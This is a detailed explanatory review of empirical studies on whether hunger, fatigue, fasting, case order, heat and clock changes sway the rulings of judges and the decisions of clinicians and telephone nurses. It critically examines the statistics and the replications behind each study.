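The order of cases may also not have been random. Clerks called drivers in the order they had processed them, which court staff described as random. The charges may well have been unrelated to the order, but drivers who turned up early could have been better prepared, for example by bringing proof that they had renewed a licence. Hemrajani and Hobert controlled for the type of offence, the number of charges, the plea and whether the driver had a lawyer, but not for preparation. They also assumed in their main model that judges start afresh at 1pm, so that model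 does not test whether lunch restores them.

For *Tired Judges?*, Torres and Williams (2022) used observers' records of 284 bail hearings held in two New Jersey courts before the state reformed its bail system. They measured fatigue by a case's place in the order and how long the session had lasted. As fatigue increased on these measures, one of the two judges engaged less with defendants, and both judges' bail amounts varied. Fatigue had no clear effect on whether the judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations.

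Observers can record things that court files leave out, such as whether the judge talks to the defendant. But the sample of 284 hearings is small. If half are early and half are late, the margin of error on the difference in a yes-or-no outcome is up to about 12 points either way, so an effect like the 6-point decline in the big-city court would usually go undetected. With only two judges, the study also can't show whether the one who became less engaged was typical.

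### Judges who fast for Ramadan

None of these courts recorded when a judge had last eaten. Ramadan provides a different kind of evidence, because observant Muslims go without food and water from dawn to sunset for a month. For *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India* (2023), Mehmood, Seror and Chen analysed 5,848 criminal cases from Pakistan between 1950 and 2016 and 372,089 from India between 1997 and 2018, a total of about 378,000 cases and 8,600 judges. The AFP news report *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023) gives the rounder figures in the paper's abstract, half a million cases and 10,000 judges.

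Courts in both countries assign cases to judges at random, subject to workload, so Muslim and non-Muslim judges should receive similar cases. The length of the fast also varies for reasons unrelated to the courts. The Islamic calendar follows the moon, so over the years Ramadan moves through the seasons, from short winter days to long summer ones. Latitude matters too: on the same date, the fast can differ by up to two hours between Kupwara in the north of India and Tirunelveli in the south. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

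chance of acquittal = η × fasting hours + effect of Ramadan + effect of day length + effects of district and date + controls

Fasting hours equal the length of the day during Ramadan and zero in the rest of the year. The coefficient η therefore measures how much more an extra hour of daylight changes acquittals in Ramadan than in other months. The estimates, in percentage points per hour with 95% confidence intervals, were:

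| | Muslim judges | Non-Muslim judges |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | +4.2 (0.1 to 8.3) | +1.2 (−4.3 to 6.7) |
| India | +6.7 (−0.5 to 14.0) | +3.2 (−1.2 to 7.7) |

The evidence that fasting makes Muslim judges more lenient is weaker than Mehmood and colleagues' summary suggests. They report a 10% higher chance of acquittal for each extra hour of fasting, but only the estimate for Muslim judges in Pakistan is significant at the 5% level, and the confidence intervals for Muslim and non-Muslim judges overlap heavily. When the researchers put both groups of Indian judges into one regression, the groups differed by 0.01 points per hour for non-violent crimes, which made up almost 99% of the cases. For violent crimes the difference was 0.9 points, and not quite significant.

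In *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, Wu (2026) reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same numbers. The estimate for Pakistan also held up with different control variables, but it was no longer statistically significant when Wu allowed for verdicts in the same month being similar. This adjustment is reasonable because all the courts in a country observe Ramadan at the same time, so thousands of verdicts may contain far fewer independent tests of a long fast. Wu still considers the main finding robust.

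The difference is larger when whole months are compared. In India, Muslim judges' acquittal rate was about 20 percentage points higher during Ramadan than at other times, while non-Muslim judges showed no such change. Press accounts describe this as a 40% increase, which is relative to the average acquittal rate. The AFP report applies the 40% figure to both countries, but the paper gives it only for India.

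Higher courts were also less likely to overturn the verdicts. Among 19,914 Indian cases that went to appeal, each extra hour of fasting reduced the chance of reversal by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 22%. Over the whole month, the reduction for Muslim judges was about 10 points. Mehmood (2023) put this reduction at 25 points in *Quality of Justice*, a column about the research.

Mehmood and colleagues use the reversals to distinguish between two explanations. Judges in a forgiving mood might lower their threshold for acquittal, in which case higher courts should overturn more of their acquittals. Judges who felt a stronger duty to get the answer right might examine the evidence more closely and tell the guilty from the innocent more accurately. The lower reversal rate supports the second explanation only weakly, because fewer than one case in 300 went to appeal and the main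 figure combines overturned acquittals with overturned convictions. If higher courts overturn acquittals less often than convictions, a rise in acquittals could reduce the reversal rate without any improvement in judgment.

### Hunger or the meaning of the ritual

A fasting judge is hungry and thirsty, but Ramadan also calls for prayer, reflection and self-restraint. Comparing Muslim judges with non-Muslim judges controls for anything that affects every court during the month, but it can't separate the effects of hunger and thirst from those of religious observance, because Muslim judges experience them together.

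The length of the fast doesn't separate them well either. The study measured the length of the whole day's fast, not the time since the judge's last meal, though the AFP report's statement that judges became more lenient the longer they went without food could suggest otherwise. Summer days start earlier and end later, so when one fast is two hours longer than another, a judge ruling at noon has gone only about one hour longer without food. Long fasts also come with short nights, so judges may be getting less sleep.

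Some of the results suggest that the leniency comes from the ritual rather than from hunger. In India, Muslim judges became more lenient than their colleagues during Ramadan as a whole, but in the combined regression they responded to longer fasts in much the same way as their colleagues. A month-long change of attitude would produce this pattern more easily than hunger would. Seror told AFP that the leniency might reflect an idea of clemency, "a little like the spirit of Christmas among Christians". Judges in Pakistan apparently noticed the change themselves, as they told Mehmood that they were too lenient during Ramadan.

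The study measures only the net effect of fasting, so hunger could make judges harsher if the ritual makes them more lenient by a larger amount. Still, the result shows that going without food does not necessarily make a court harsher overall.

### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Comparison | Change in rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Shroff and Vamvourellis | About three hours before a meal | Releases down 6 points |
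| Shroff and Vamvourellis | Just after lunch, compared with just before | No clear change |
| Hemrajani and Hobert | Start and end of an arraignment session | Dismissals down about 12 points |
| Torres and Williams | Later in a bail session | No clear change in departures from prosecutors' recommendations |
| Mehmood and colleagues | One more hour of fasting a day | Acquittals by Muslim judges up 4 points (Pakistan) or 7 points (India) |

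Releases at bail hearings and dismissals in traffic court both decline within a session, as favorable rulings did in the Israeli parole data, but the declines are much smaller. Converted to Cohen's d in the same way, the drop is about 0.14 for releases and about 0.37 for dismissals, compared with almost 2 for the parole result. The larger drop comes from one-minute traffic decisions, and a driver who loses can still go to trial. The Ramadan effect has the opposite sign, but it reflects a different influence, so it can't be averaged with the others into one figure for tired or hungry judges.

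In the big-city court, the choice of judge mattered more than the hour. Shroff and Vamvourellis compared very similar cases of men with no record who were arrested for misdemeanour assault. Among the 11 judges who had heard at least 100 of these cases, release rates had a standard deviation of almost 10 points. With 100 cases per judge, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, and subtracting the squares leaves level noise of about 9 points. A steady 6-point fall over a session has a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. The difference between judges is more than 25 times as large when both are squared, as in the error equation. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also found that outcomes depended on the magistrate in individual bail hearings for misdemeanours. In the Arkansas traffic courts, however, Hemrajani and Hobert found no significant differences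 between judges, so the time of the hearing may have mattered more there.

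## US asylum courts: the previous ruling and the outdoor temperature

US immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution in their home countries can stay in the United States. Applicants who lose their cases face deportation. The government releases records of these decisions, and researchers have used them to test whether two irrelevant factors, the judge's ruling in the previous case and the temperature outside, influence the outcome.

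Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied 150,357 asylum decisions that 357 judges in 45 courts made between 1985 and 2013. The judges granted 29% of the applications. A hearing typically took several hours and a judge decided about two asylum cases a day, so these judges ruled much more slowly than the Israeli parole boards or the Arkansas traffic courts.

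Each court assigned incoming cases to its judges at random, and the judges heard them in order of arrival. Exceptions usually resulted from something the applicant did months earlier, such as filing on an additional issue. The strength of cases could still vary over time, for example if a war sent a wave of refugees to one city. But that would put similar cases next to each other and make successive rulings agree more often. The researchers found that successive rulings agreed less often than they should.

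### Fewer grants after a grant

Chen and colleagues estimated how much a grant in the previous case changed the chance of a grant in the current one. They controlled for the applicant's nationality, the time of day, the judge's usual grant rate and the recent rulings of other judges in the same court. The effect grew as they narrowed the sample:

| Decisions included | Number | Change after a grant (percentage points) |
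|---|---|---|
| All | 150,357 | −0.5 |
| Excluding judges who grant under 20% or over 80% of similar cases | 80,733 | −1.1 |
| Also requiring the previous case to be on the same day | 36,389 | −1.6 |
| Also requiring both applications to be of the same type | 23,990 | −3.3 |

Applications are either affirmative, when the applicant comes forward, or defensive, when the applicant is resisting deportation. The 3.3-point figure that the paper emphasises comes from a sixth of the decisions. The estimate for all decisions is not significant at the 5% level.

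In the narrowest sample, the chance of a grant fell by 6.2 percentage points after a previous grant if the two applicants had the same nationality, and by 2.0 points if they did not. The drop was 4.8 points for judges with up to eight years' experience and 1.6 points for more experienced judges. After two grants in a row, the chance of a grant was 5.5 points lower than after two denials.

To convert the effect into a number of changed rulings, call the overall grant rate *a* and the size of the drop *d*. If the overall rate would be the same without the effect, a previous denial raises the chance of a grant by *d* × *a*, and a previous grant lowers it by *d* × (1 − *a*). Weighting these by how often each occurs gives:

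share of rulings changed = 2 × *d* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

By this formula, the order of cases changed 1.6% of rulings in the narrowest sample, but about 0.2% of all rulings, affecting roughly 340 people. Which judge heard the case mattered far more. Chen and colleagues cite a four-year period in New York when two judges granted fewer than 10% of applications and three granted more than 80%. In San Francisco, judges' denial rates recently ranged from 1.3% to 91.6%, according to *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains government records.

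The way the researchers identified families could exaggerate the effect. They counted each family as one case, but had to infer who was related from details such as nationality, lawyer and hearing time, and also from the judge's decision. Two unrelated applicants who matched on everything else would therefore count as one case if they got the same decision, but as two if they got different ones. This removes some pairs of identical rulings, so judges appear to alternate more than they did. It can't explain the 2-point drop between applicants of different nationalities, because the researchers never merged those, but it may have contributed to the 6-point drop between applicants of the same nationality.

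### How short series create false reversals

To measure a judge's reaction to the previous ruling, researchers have to account for how lenient the judge is in general. Lenient judges often grant asylum after a grant because they often grant it. Researchers can compare each ruling with the judge's own average, but in a short series this makes judges seem to alternate between granting and denying even if they don't.

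If a judge decides six cases by tossing a coin and happens to grant three, each granted case has two grants among the other five rulings (40%), and each denied case has three (60%). A grant therefore seems to lower the chance of another by 20 percentage points, even though the tosses are independent. In general, if a judge grants *k* of *T* cases, the two rates are (*k* − 1)/(*T* − 1) and *k*/(*T* − 1), and the false effect is their difference, −1/(*T* − 1).

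This is only −0.2 points for the average judge in the asylum data, who has about 420 decisions. For a judge with 100 decisions, the minimum for inclusion, it is −1 point, twice the estimated effect in the full sample.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the current ruling out of the judge's average, so that a grant no longer raises the average used to predict it. They also controlled for the number of grants among the judge's last five rulings. Ordinary judge averages gave slightly more negative estimates, as expected. If the controls capture leniency imperfectly, the remaining differences between judges would make the alternation look smaller than it is.

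Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that a related bias affects studies of streaks. If many people each toss a fair coin three times and calculate the share of heads among their own tosses that follow a head, their shares average about 42% (5/12). Pooling all the tosses that follow a head gives the correct 50%. The bias had affected a famous study of the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Correcting for it reversed the study's conclusion. The asylum analysis pools rulings instead of averaging a separate share for each judge.

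### Loan officers and baseball umpires

Nobody knows which asylum rulings were correct. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in two settings where they could identify mistakes.

In the first, an experiment in India by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 188 bank loan officers reviewed real, previously processed applications in sessions of six. The experimenters randomised the order and knew which loans had performed well. When officers earned a flat 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Among officers who usually approved between 30% and 70% of loans, the drop was 23 points, though this figure comes from only about 280 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 35 points. When pay depended on accuracy, the drop disappeared in the full group and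 shrank to about 5 points in the 30% to 70% group.

The experiment had its own version of the fixed-total problem. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one less likely to be good. The officers did not know this, and they were poor at telling the loans apart, approving 78% of the good ones and 62% of the bad ones. An officer who judged each file on its merits would therefore be only about 0.6 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after an approval than after a rejection. If officers had worked out the pattern and exploited it, the effect should have been strongest when accuracy paid best, but it was weakest then.

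The second setting was Major League Baseball. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it missed. Cameras recorded the location of about 1.5 million such pitches from 2008 to 2012. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call was a strike. When no other pitch came between the two calls, the drop was 1.5 points. It was 3.5 points for pitches within 1.5 inches of the edge of the zone and only 0.2 points for obvious ones.

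### The gambler's fallacy and its rivals

Chen and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy best explains their results, and they adapted a model by the economist Matthew Rabin to show how. The fallacy is the belief that a random process corrects itself, so that tails is due after several heads in a row.

Suppose 30% of asylum cases are strong and they arrive in random order. A judge who commits the gambler's fallacy expects even a short run of cases to match that rate, as if drawing from a box of ten cases of which three are strong. After a strong case, two of the remaining nine are strong, so the judge puts the chance that the next case is strong at 22%. After a weak case, the judge puts it at 33%. The judge then combines this expectation with the evidence. The expectation hardly matters when the evidence is clear, but it can decide a close case. The model therefore predicts a stronger effect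 for borderline pitches.

A contrast effect would look similar. An ordinary application would seem weak after a strong one, even if the judge had expected nothing in advance. The strength of the previous case should then matter even when the ruling was the same. The researchers found no reliable sign of this among judges or loan officers, but their measures of strength were imperfect. Umpires reversed themselves slightly more after obvious pitches than after borderline ones, which fits a contrast effect. So does a later analysis of US asylum records from the same years. In *The Relativity of Racial Perception*, Chen and Nagarathinam report that judges were 0.25% more likely to deny asylum for each point of contrast between the applicant's skin tone and the previous applicant's. A mistaken belief about streaks would not obviously produce this pattern.

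Quotas are another possible explanation. None of the three groups had an official quota, but people may set their own. A judge with a quota should respond to how many of the last two applicants won, not their order. Compared with two denials, asylum judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant after a denial followed by a grant, but only 0.8 points less likely after a grant followed by a denial. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0503). Among loan officers, order had the opposite effect, which fits neither explanation well. The best evidence against quotas comes from the umpires, who clearly reacted more to the latest call than to the one before it.

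Umpires reversed themselves more after correct calls than after incorrect ones, which suggests they weren't trying to make up for a bad call against one team.

Some researchers think that umpires' expectations are accurate. A blog post, *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* (2017), collects three versions of this argument. Pitchers sometimes aim outside the strike zone, for example when the batter has two strikes and no balls. An umpire unsure where a pitch went would then be right more often by calling it a ball. This could explain why calls vary with the count of balls and strikes, but Chen and colleagues controlled for the count. They also found that pitchers were slightly more likely to throw into the zone after a called strike, so accurate expectations should have produced more strike calls in a row. Under the rules, only the pitch's location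 matters, so even an accurate expectation is an irrelevant influence.

In the Israeli parole data, Daljord and colleagues found that past approvals made another approval more likely, so the alternation seen in the asylum courts is not a general feature of judging. No one appears to have published a direct reanalysis of the asylum result.

### Asylum rulings on hot days

Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, linked about 207,000 asylum cases from January 2000 to August 2004 to the weather on the day of the hearing. They compared hotter and cooler days in the same city and calendar month, and adjusted for the judge, the applicant's nationality, air pollution and other weather. Courts set hearing dates long in advance, so the weather should be unrelated to a case's merits. They estimated that each additional 10°F (5.6°C) lowered the grant rate by 1.1 percentage points, or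 6.55% of its average, even though the courtrooms had climate control.

The legal scholar Holger Spamann re-examined their public data and code. In *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022), Spamann corrected the errors one group at a time:

| Analysis | Cases | Change in grants per 10°F (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 206,924 | −1.07 | −1.88 to −0.31 |
| Correct places and hours for the weather | 202,963 | −0.67 | −1.45 to 0.20 |
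| Repaired pollution data | 248,587 | −0.48 | −1.14 to 0.04 |
| Only cases the judge granted or denied | 138,938 | −0.39 | −1.50 to 0.66 |
| Same, for 1990–2019 | 606,754 | +0.30 | −0.01 to 0.82 |

The original analysis used temperatures from distant cities for seven courts. For example, it used measurements from Arlington, Texas, for the court in Arlington, Virginia. It also averaged the temperature from 6am to 4pm Greenwich Mean Time without converting to local time. In winter, that is 1am to 11am in New York and 10pm to 8am in Los Angeles.

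The pollution problem was a gap in the carbon monoxide data, which had led Heyes and Saberian to drop every case from 2001. Spamann restored those cases. The last correction removed cases that ended without a ruling, since applicants themselves had withdrawn 20% of the original cases and abandoned 7%.

These corrections remove the evidence for an effect in 2000–2004 but do not rule one out, because the interval in the fourth row still includes the original estimate. Data from the longer period rule out an effect of that size. For that analysis, Spamann also used the hearing date instead of the date the case closed, because judges who rule in writing can choose when to finish.

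In their reply, *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022), Heyes and Saberian fixed errors and still found a significant effect of about the original size. Spamann attributed this result to their exclusion of Chinese applicants, who made up a quarter of the cases. In the corrected data, the estimate was −0.97 points without Chinese applicants and a nonsignificant −0.37 points with them. Heyes and Saberian said they excluded these applicants because most successful Chinese claims concerned coercive population control and were unlike other claims.

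That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why heat would affect only the other claims. The two estimates are consistent only if an extra 10°F *raised* Chinese applicants' chances by roughly 1.4 points. In the data for 1990–2019, excluding Chinese applicants made almost no difference (+0.29 instead of +0.30). But the exclusion may not account for the whole disagreement. When Spamann left Chinese applicants out of his corrected data for 2000–2004, the estimate was −0.59, and he did not identify the cause of the remaining gap.

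Spamann also found no effect of temperature in about 470,000 federal criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. The estimated change in prison terms for each 10°F was close to zero, with a confidence interval of less than 1% either way. A study of criminal courts in New South Wales, Australia, produced a similar result.

He concludes that weather effects on judges are "at most small and probably nonexistent", but studies of other courts link heat to harsher outcomes. *Heat and law enforcement*, which uses criminal records from Texas, reports that on hot days judges dismiss fewer cases and give longer prison sentences and higher fines. Craigie et al., in *Temperature and convictions*, link heat to higher conviction rates in India, but they can't tell whether it affects the judges or the witnesses, defendants and prosecutors. The asylum result was wrong about US immigration courts, and whether heat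 affects judges elsewhere is unsettled.

### Sentences after the clocks change

Researchers have also linked prison sentences to other events outside the courtroom, including football losses (Eren and Mocan, 2018) and the start of daylight saving time. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) argued that judges punish more harshly when short of sleep. People lose about 40 minutes of sleep on average when the clocks go forward. In US federal courts from 1992 to 2003, prison sentences given on the Monday after the change were about 5% longer than on the Mondays before and after it (p = .005). The extra hour in autumn had no effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*. One reader commented under the release that this finding and the Israeli parole study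 made it obvious that AI should replace judges.

Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, disputed the result on three grounds. The published estimate came from a different statistical model than the one the article described, and the described model gave no significant effect. The analysis also covered only the length of prison sentences and ignored the judge's decision whether to imprison someone at all.

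The second omission can make lenient judges look harsh. If a judge gives three offenders 6, 24 and 36 months in prison, the average sentence is 22 months. If the first offender gets probation instead, the average prison sentence rises to 30 months, although nobody was punished more harshly. Something like this may have happened, because in Spamann's 2017 draft the results for whether judges imposed prison pointed in the opposite direction from the results for sentence length. When he allowed for both choices, the effect on sentences became much smaller and was no longer significant.

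His third objection was that the effect did not appear in new data. The original study stopped at 2003 because the US Sentencing Commission does not publish sentencing dates for later years, but TRAC had obtained them through freedom of information requests. In the data from 2004 to 2016, Spamann found no evidence of harsher sentencing after the clock change. In the draft, prison sentences on the Mondays after the change were slightly shorter and less common on average. The original data covered thousands of sentences but only 12 of these Mondays, one each spring, so a few unusual days could have strongly affected the result.

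## Nurses on telephone lines and decision fatigue in medicine

Danziger and colleagues took their explanation of the parole rulings from social psychology. Roy Baumeister had proposed that self-control draws on a limited store of mental energy, so each act of will leaves less for the next. Psychologists call the drained state ego depletion. Later experiments suggested that making choices drains the same store. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, point out that the first formal definition of decision fatigue treated it as a symptom of ego depletion.

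### Ego depletion and its replications

The usual laboratory test has two tasks. One group starts with a task that requires self-control and the other with an easier version, and then everyone does the same second task. If self-control draws on a limited store, the first group should do worse on the second task.

In 2016 Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues published a replication from 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. Participants pressed a key when a word contained the letter "e", but those in the depletion group had to hold back if another vowel was close by. On the second task the groups differed by d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and Vohs objected that the letter task was a poor way to cause depletion. Vohs then led a test that used different procedures in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants. The results, published in 2021, showed a nonsignificant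 effect (d = 0.06). In the same year Dang and colleagues reported a small but significant effect (d = 0.10) from 12 laboratories that used a different pair of tasks.

These results undermine most of the original theory, but they don't settle whether a day of hard decisions changes a doctor's judgment, because the first task in such experiments takes minutes, while a clinic lasts hours. Newer theories also don't rely on the idea of a store of energy. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* (2026) describes one that treats fatigue as a signal that attention would be better used elsewhere. In this theory, a tired doctor can still think hard but is less willing to.

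The newer theories don't specify which decision is the easy one, so fatigue could push decisions in either direction, a problem Daljord and colleagues noted in the parole debate. Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg (2021), in *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, expected tired doctors to order fewer tests because ordering takes effort. Researchers who study telephone nurses, by contrast, expect tired nurses to refer more patients because referral is the safe choice.

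### Prescriptions and screening orders by the hour

The best-known medical study, by Linder and colleagues (2014), covered 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians for respiratory infections. The clinicians were 26% more likely to prescribe antibiotics in the fourth hour of a half-day session than in the first, according to Consultant360's *'Decision fatigue' may lead to unnecessary antibiotics*. For infections that sometimes need antibiotics, a BMJ blog post gives prescribing rates of 41% at 8am and 46% at 11am, then 44% at 1pm and 48% at 4pm. A rise from 41% to 46% increases the probability by 12% and the odds by 23%, so the 26% is probably a change in odds.

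A much larger study did not find this pattern. Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, analysed 2 million visits to Israeli military clinics, including 95,809 for upper respiratory infections. Doctors prescribed antibiotics for 9.7% of these infections at 8am and 9.6% at noon. A 26% rise in the odds would have raised the noon rate to about 12%.

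Other decisions in the military clinics did change. Doctors gave sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8am and 8.0% at 4pm, while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Gutman and colleagues attribute both trends to fatigue, arguing that refusing leave suits the army and referring a patient saves effort. But they did not adjust their hourly comparisons for why soldiers came, and soldiers too ill to work may go to the clinic first thing in the morning.

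Cancer screening is a better test in this respect, because guidelines recommend it for everyone in an age group. Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering*, studied 33 practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey and included only patients who were due for a test:

| Appointment | Breast screening ordered | Colorectal screening ordered |
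|---|---|---|
| 8am | 63.7% | 36.5% |
| 11am | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| Noon | 56.2% | 34.4% |
| 5pm | about 48% | 23.4% |

The researchers compared patients of the same doctor, whose recorded characteristics were similar throughout the day. After adjustment, the odds that a doctor ordered each kind of screening fell by about 6% an hour. The difference persisted over the following year, in which 33.2% of the women with 8am appointments had a mammogram, compared with 17.8% of those seen at 5pm.

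Hsiang and colleagues could not separate fatigue from other effects of the time of day. A doctor who is running behind may put off a conversation about screening without being tired, and patients at the end of the day may want to go home. The recovery over lunch was also weak. The adjusted odds of a breast-screening order were 0.55 times the 8am odds at 11am and 0.64 times at 1pm, when a rested doctor should have been back near the 8am level. The hour is an irrelevant influence whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on whether doctors are tired, in which case breaks would help, or running late, in which case they need longer appointments.

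### Five kinds of drug in Australia

Maier and colleagues tried to solve the problem of direction by making opposite predictions for different drugs. They expected prescriptions for antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives) to rise over the day, because giving patients the drug they want is easier than arguing. They expected prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, and osteoporosis drugs to fall, because these prevent future illness, so a doctor has to remember them and persuade the patient.

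Maier and colleagues tested five predictions about decision fatigue on 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian general practitioners (GPs) between 2013 and 2016, and again on 234,219 visits between 2000 and 2003. Three of the predictions held in both periods. In the later sample, over 15 more patients, roughly an average day, the odds of prescribing antibiotics rose by about 9%, while those of prescribing statins fell by 21% and osteoporosis drugs by 25%. Opioid prescriptions did not change. Benzodiazepine prescriptions did not change in the earlier sample and fell slightly in the later one, contrary to the prediction. Maier and colleagues suggest that strict Australian rules make opioids and benzodiazepines an exception rather than an easy default, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

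The raw figures show a larger rise. GPs prescribed antibiotics to 10% of their first patients of the day and 16.6% of their 40th, an odds ratio of 1.8, while the adjusted model implies about 1.3 over the same range. But only GPs with very busy practices see a 40th patient, so the raw figures compare different groups of doctors, which is a form of selective dropout.

One hidden difference between patients could explain all three successful results. If people with sudden illnesses tend to get the later appointments, late patients will include more infections and fewer routine reviews, so doctors will prescribe more antibiotics and fewer preventive drugs. The data did not record whether a visit was booked in advance, and the analysis covered all visits, including those where the drug was not an option. The psychologist Julia Allan, a co-author, has argued that there is no obvious reason for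 the number of patients suited to a statin to vary over the day. Her argument is less convincing if acute visits take up more of the afternoon. The antibiotic rate also rose most between the first five patients and the next five, which is early for fatigue.

### Surgeons and Scottish nurses

Two studies came closer to isolating fatigue. *The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons' clinical decision making* (Persson, Barrafrem and colleagues, 2019) analysed 848 appointments from 133 shifts at a Swedish orthopaedic clinic. In the interview *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries*, the team explained that a patient's place in the queue should not have depended on the type or extent of their problem.

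Healthcare Economist reports that the odds of the surgeon scheduling an operation fell by 10.5% with each additional patient (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 15.8%). pslhub's *The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons clinical decision making* (2019) gives a larger headline figure, a gap of 33 percentage points between the first patients and those near the end of a shift, though members of the team later described a fall from about 40% to 20%. The regression implies an even smaller fall over a typical shift of six patients, from 40% to about 28%.

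Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on NHS 24, Scotland's medical helpline. They looked at whether the nurse arranged for the caller to see another health professional the same day, which is the safest choice but uses the most resources. The odds of this rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%). The odds rose by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. A nurse who referred half of callers just after a break would, with that increase, refer about 60% just before the next one. The change is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.22.

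Neither the total number of calls nor the total time since the start of the shift made a significant difference. This is what depletion would predict if the breaks fully restored the nurses, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that fatigue builds up over a working day.

### The Swedish registered report

Persson and Gustav Tinghög, who co-wrote the surgeon study, then helped run the strongest test of decision fatigue so far. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is based on calls to 1177, Sweden's national health line. It is a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data. They had practised on 203,100 earlier judgments, which they left out of the final test.

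The final sample contained 231,076 calls taken by 174 specialist nurses at three regional centres in the autumns of 2021 and 2022. A nurse rates how soon each caller needs to see someone in person, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). Calls go to nurses in the order they come in, so tired and fresh nurses working at the same time draw from the same pool of callers.

Only a small part of the sample allowed a fair comparison. The team selected two sets of calls:

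- **Overlapping shifts.** On weekday afternoons, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside nurses starting an afternoon one. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the others. This set had 9,648 calls.
- **Breaks.** The team compared five calls before a break of 8 to 40 minutes with five calls after it, using only busy periods with at most five minutes between calls. This set had 4,940 calls.

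They tested two hypotheses. The first was that tired nurses fall back on a personal default, the urgency rating they most often give to a particular type of call, such as one about chest pain. This follows from a theory that fatigue makes information harder to gather, so people gather less and rely more on what they already expect. The second was that tired nurses give higher urgency ratings to be on the safe side.

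Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows that the first draft of the plan made looser predictions. It proposed that tired nurses would gather less information, which shortens calls, and process it less efficiently, which lengthens them. The reviewers, including Allan, objected that such predictions could not be proved wrong, and the team moved call length to a list of exploratory questions.

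Neither hypothesis found support:

| Comparison | Outcome | Effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Personal default | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | Personal default | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before a break against after | Urgency | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

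A Bayes factor of 22 means that the data were 22 times as probable if fatigue has no effect as they were if it has an effect in the predicted direction. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 96% (22 out of 23). An ordinary significance test can't measure support for no effect, because a nonsignificant result may also mean that the study was too small to find one.

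The number depends on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis predicts. Andersson and colleagues represented the possible effects with a very wide normal curve, with a standard deviation of 10, for ratings that run from 0 to 4. More than two-thirds of that curve covers differences larger than the whole scale, which are impossible. That leaves less probability for the differences that could occur, so the hypothesis predicts any real result badly, which favours "no effect".

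The study was designed to detect effects of d = 0.2, or an odds ratio of 1.5. If the fatigue hypothesis had mostly predicted effects up to that size, the Bayes factors for the overlapping shifts would be close to neutral. They would favour no effect by about 2 to 1 for personal defaults, and favour fatigue by about 1.4 to 1 for urgency. The results around breaks would still count against fatigue by about 10 to 1 or more, because the differences between nurses there were in the opposite direction to the prediction.

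The intervals in the table are therefore a better guide than the Bayes factors. Based on the interval for urgency, a nearly complete shift is unlikely to have an effect larger than d = 0.10, which is equivalent to moving about one call in seven up one level. The best estimate is half that size.

Andersson and colleagues say their result does not rule out a weaker or more nuanced form of decision fatigue, or one that appears only in some settings. They did not measure how tired the nurses felt. They also had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so they could have missed nurses becoming worse at telling cases apart if the average rating stayed the same.

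### Why the Scottish and Swedish nurses differ

The results of the two nurse studies agree more than their titles suggest. Allan and colleagues also found no significant effect of total time on shift, which is what the overlapping shifts in the Swedish study test. Most of the Swedish morning nurses had probably had lunch not long before, so that comparison would miss an effect that depends only on the time since the last break.

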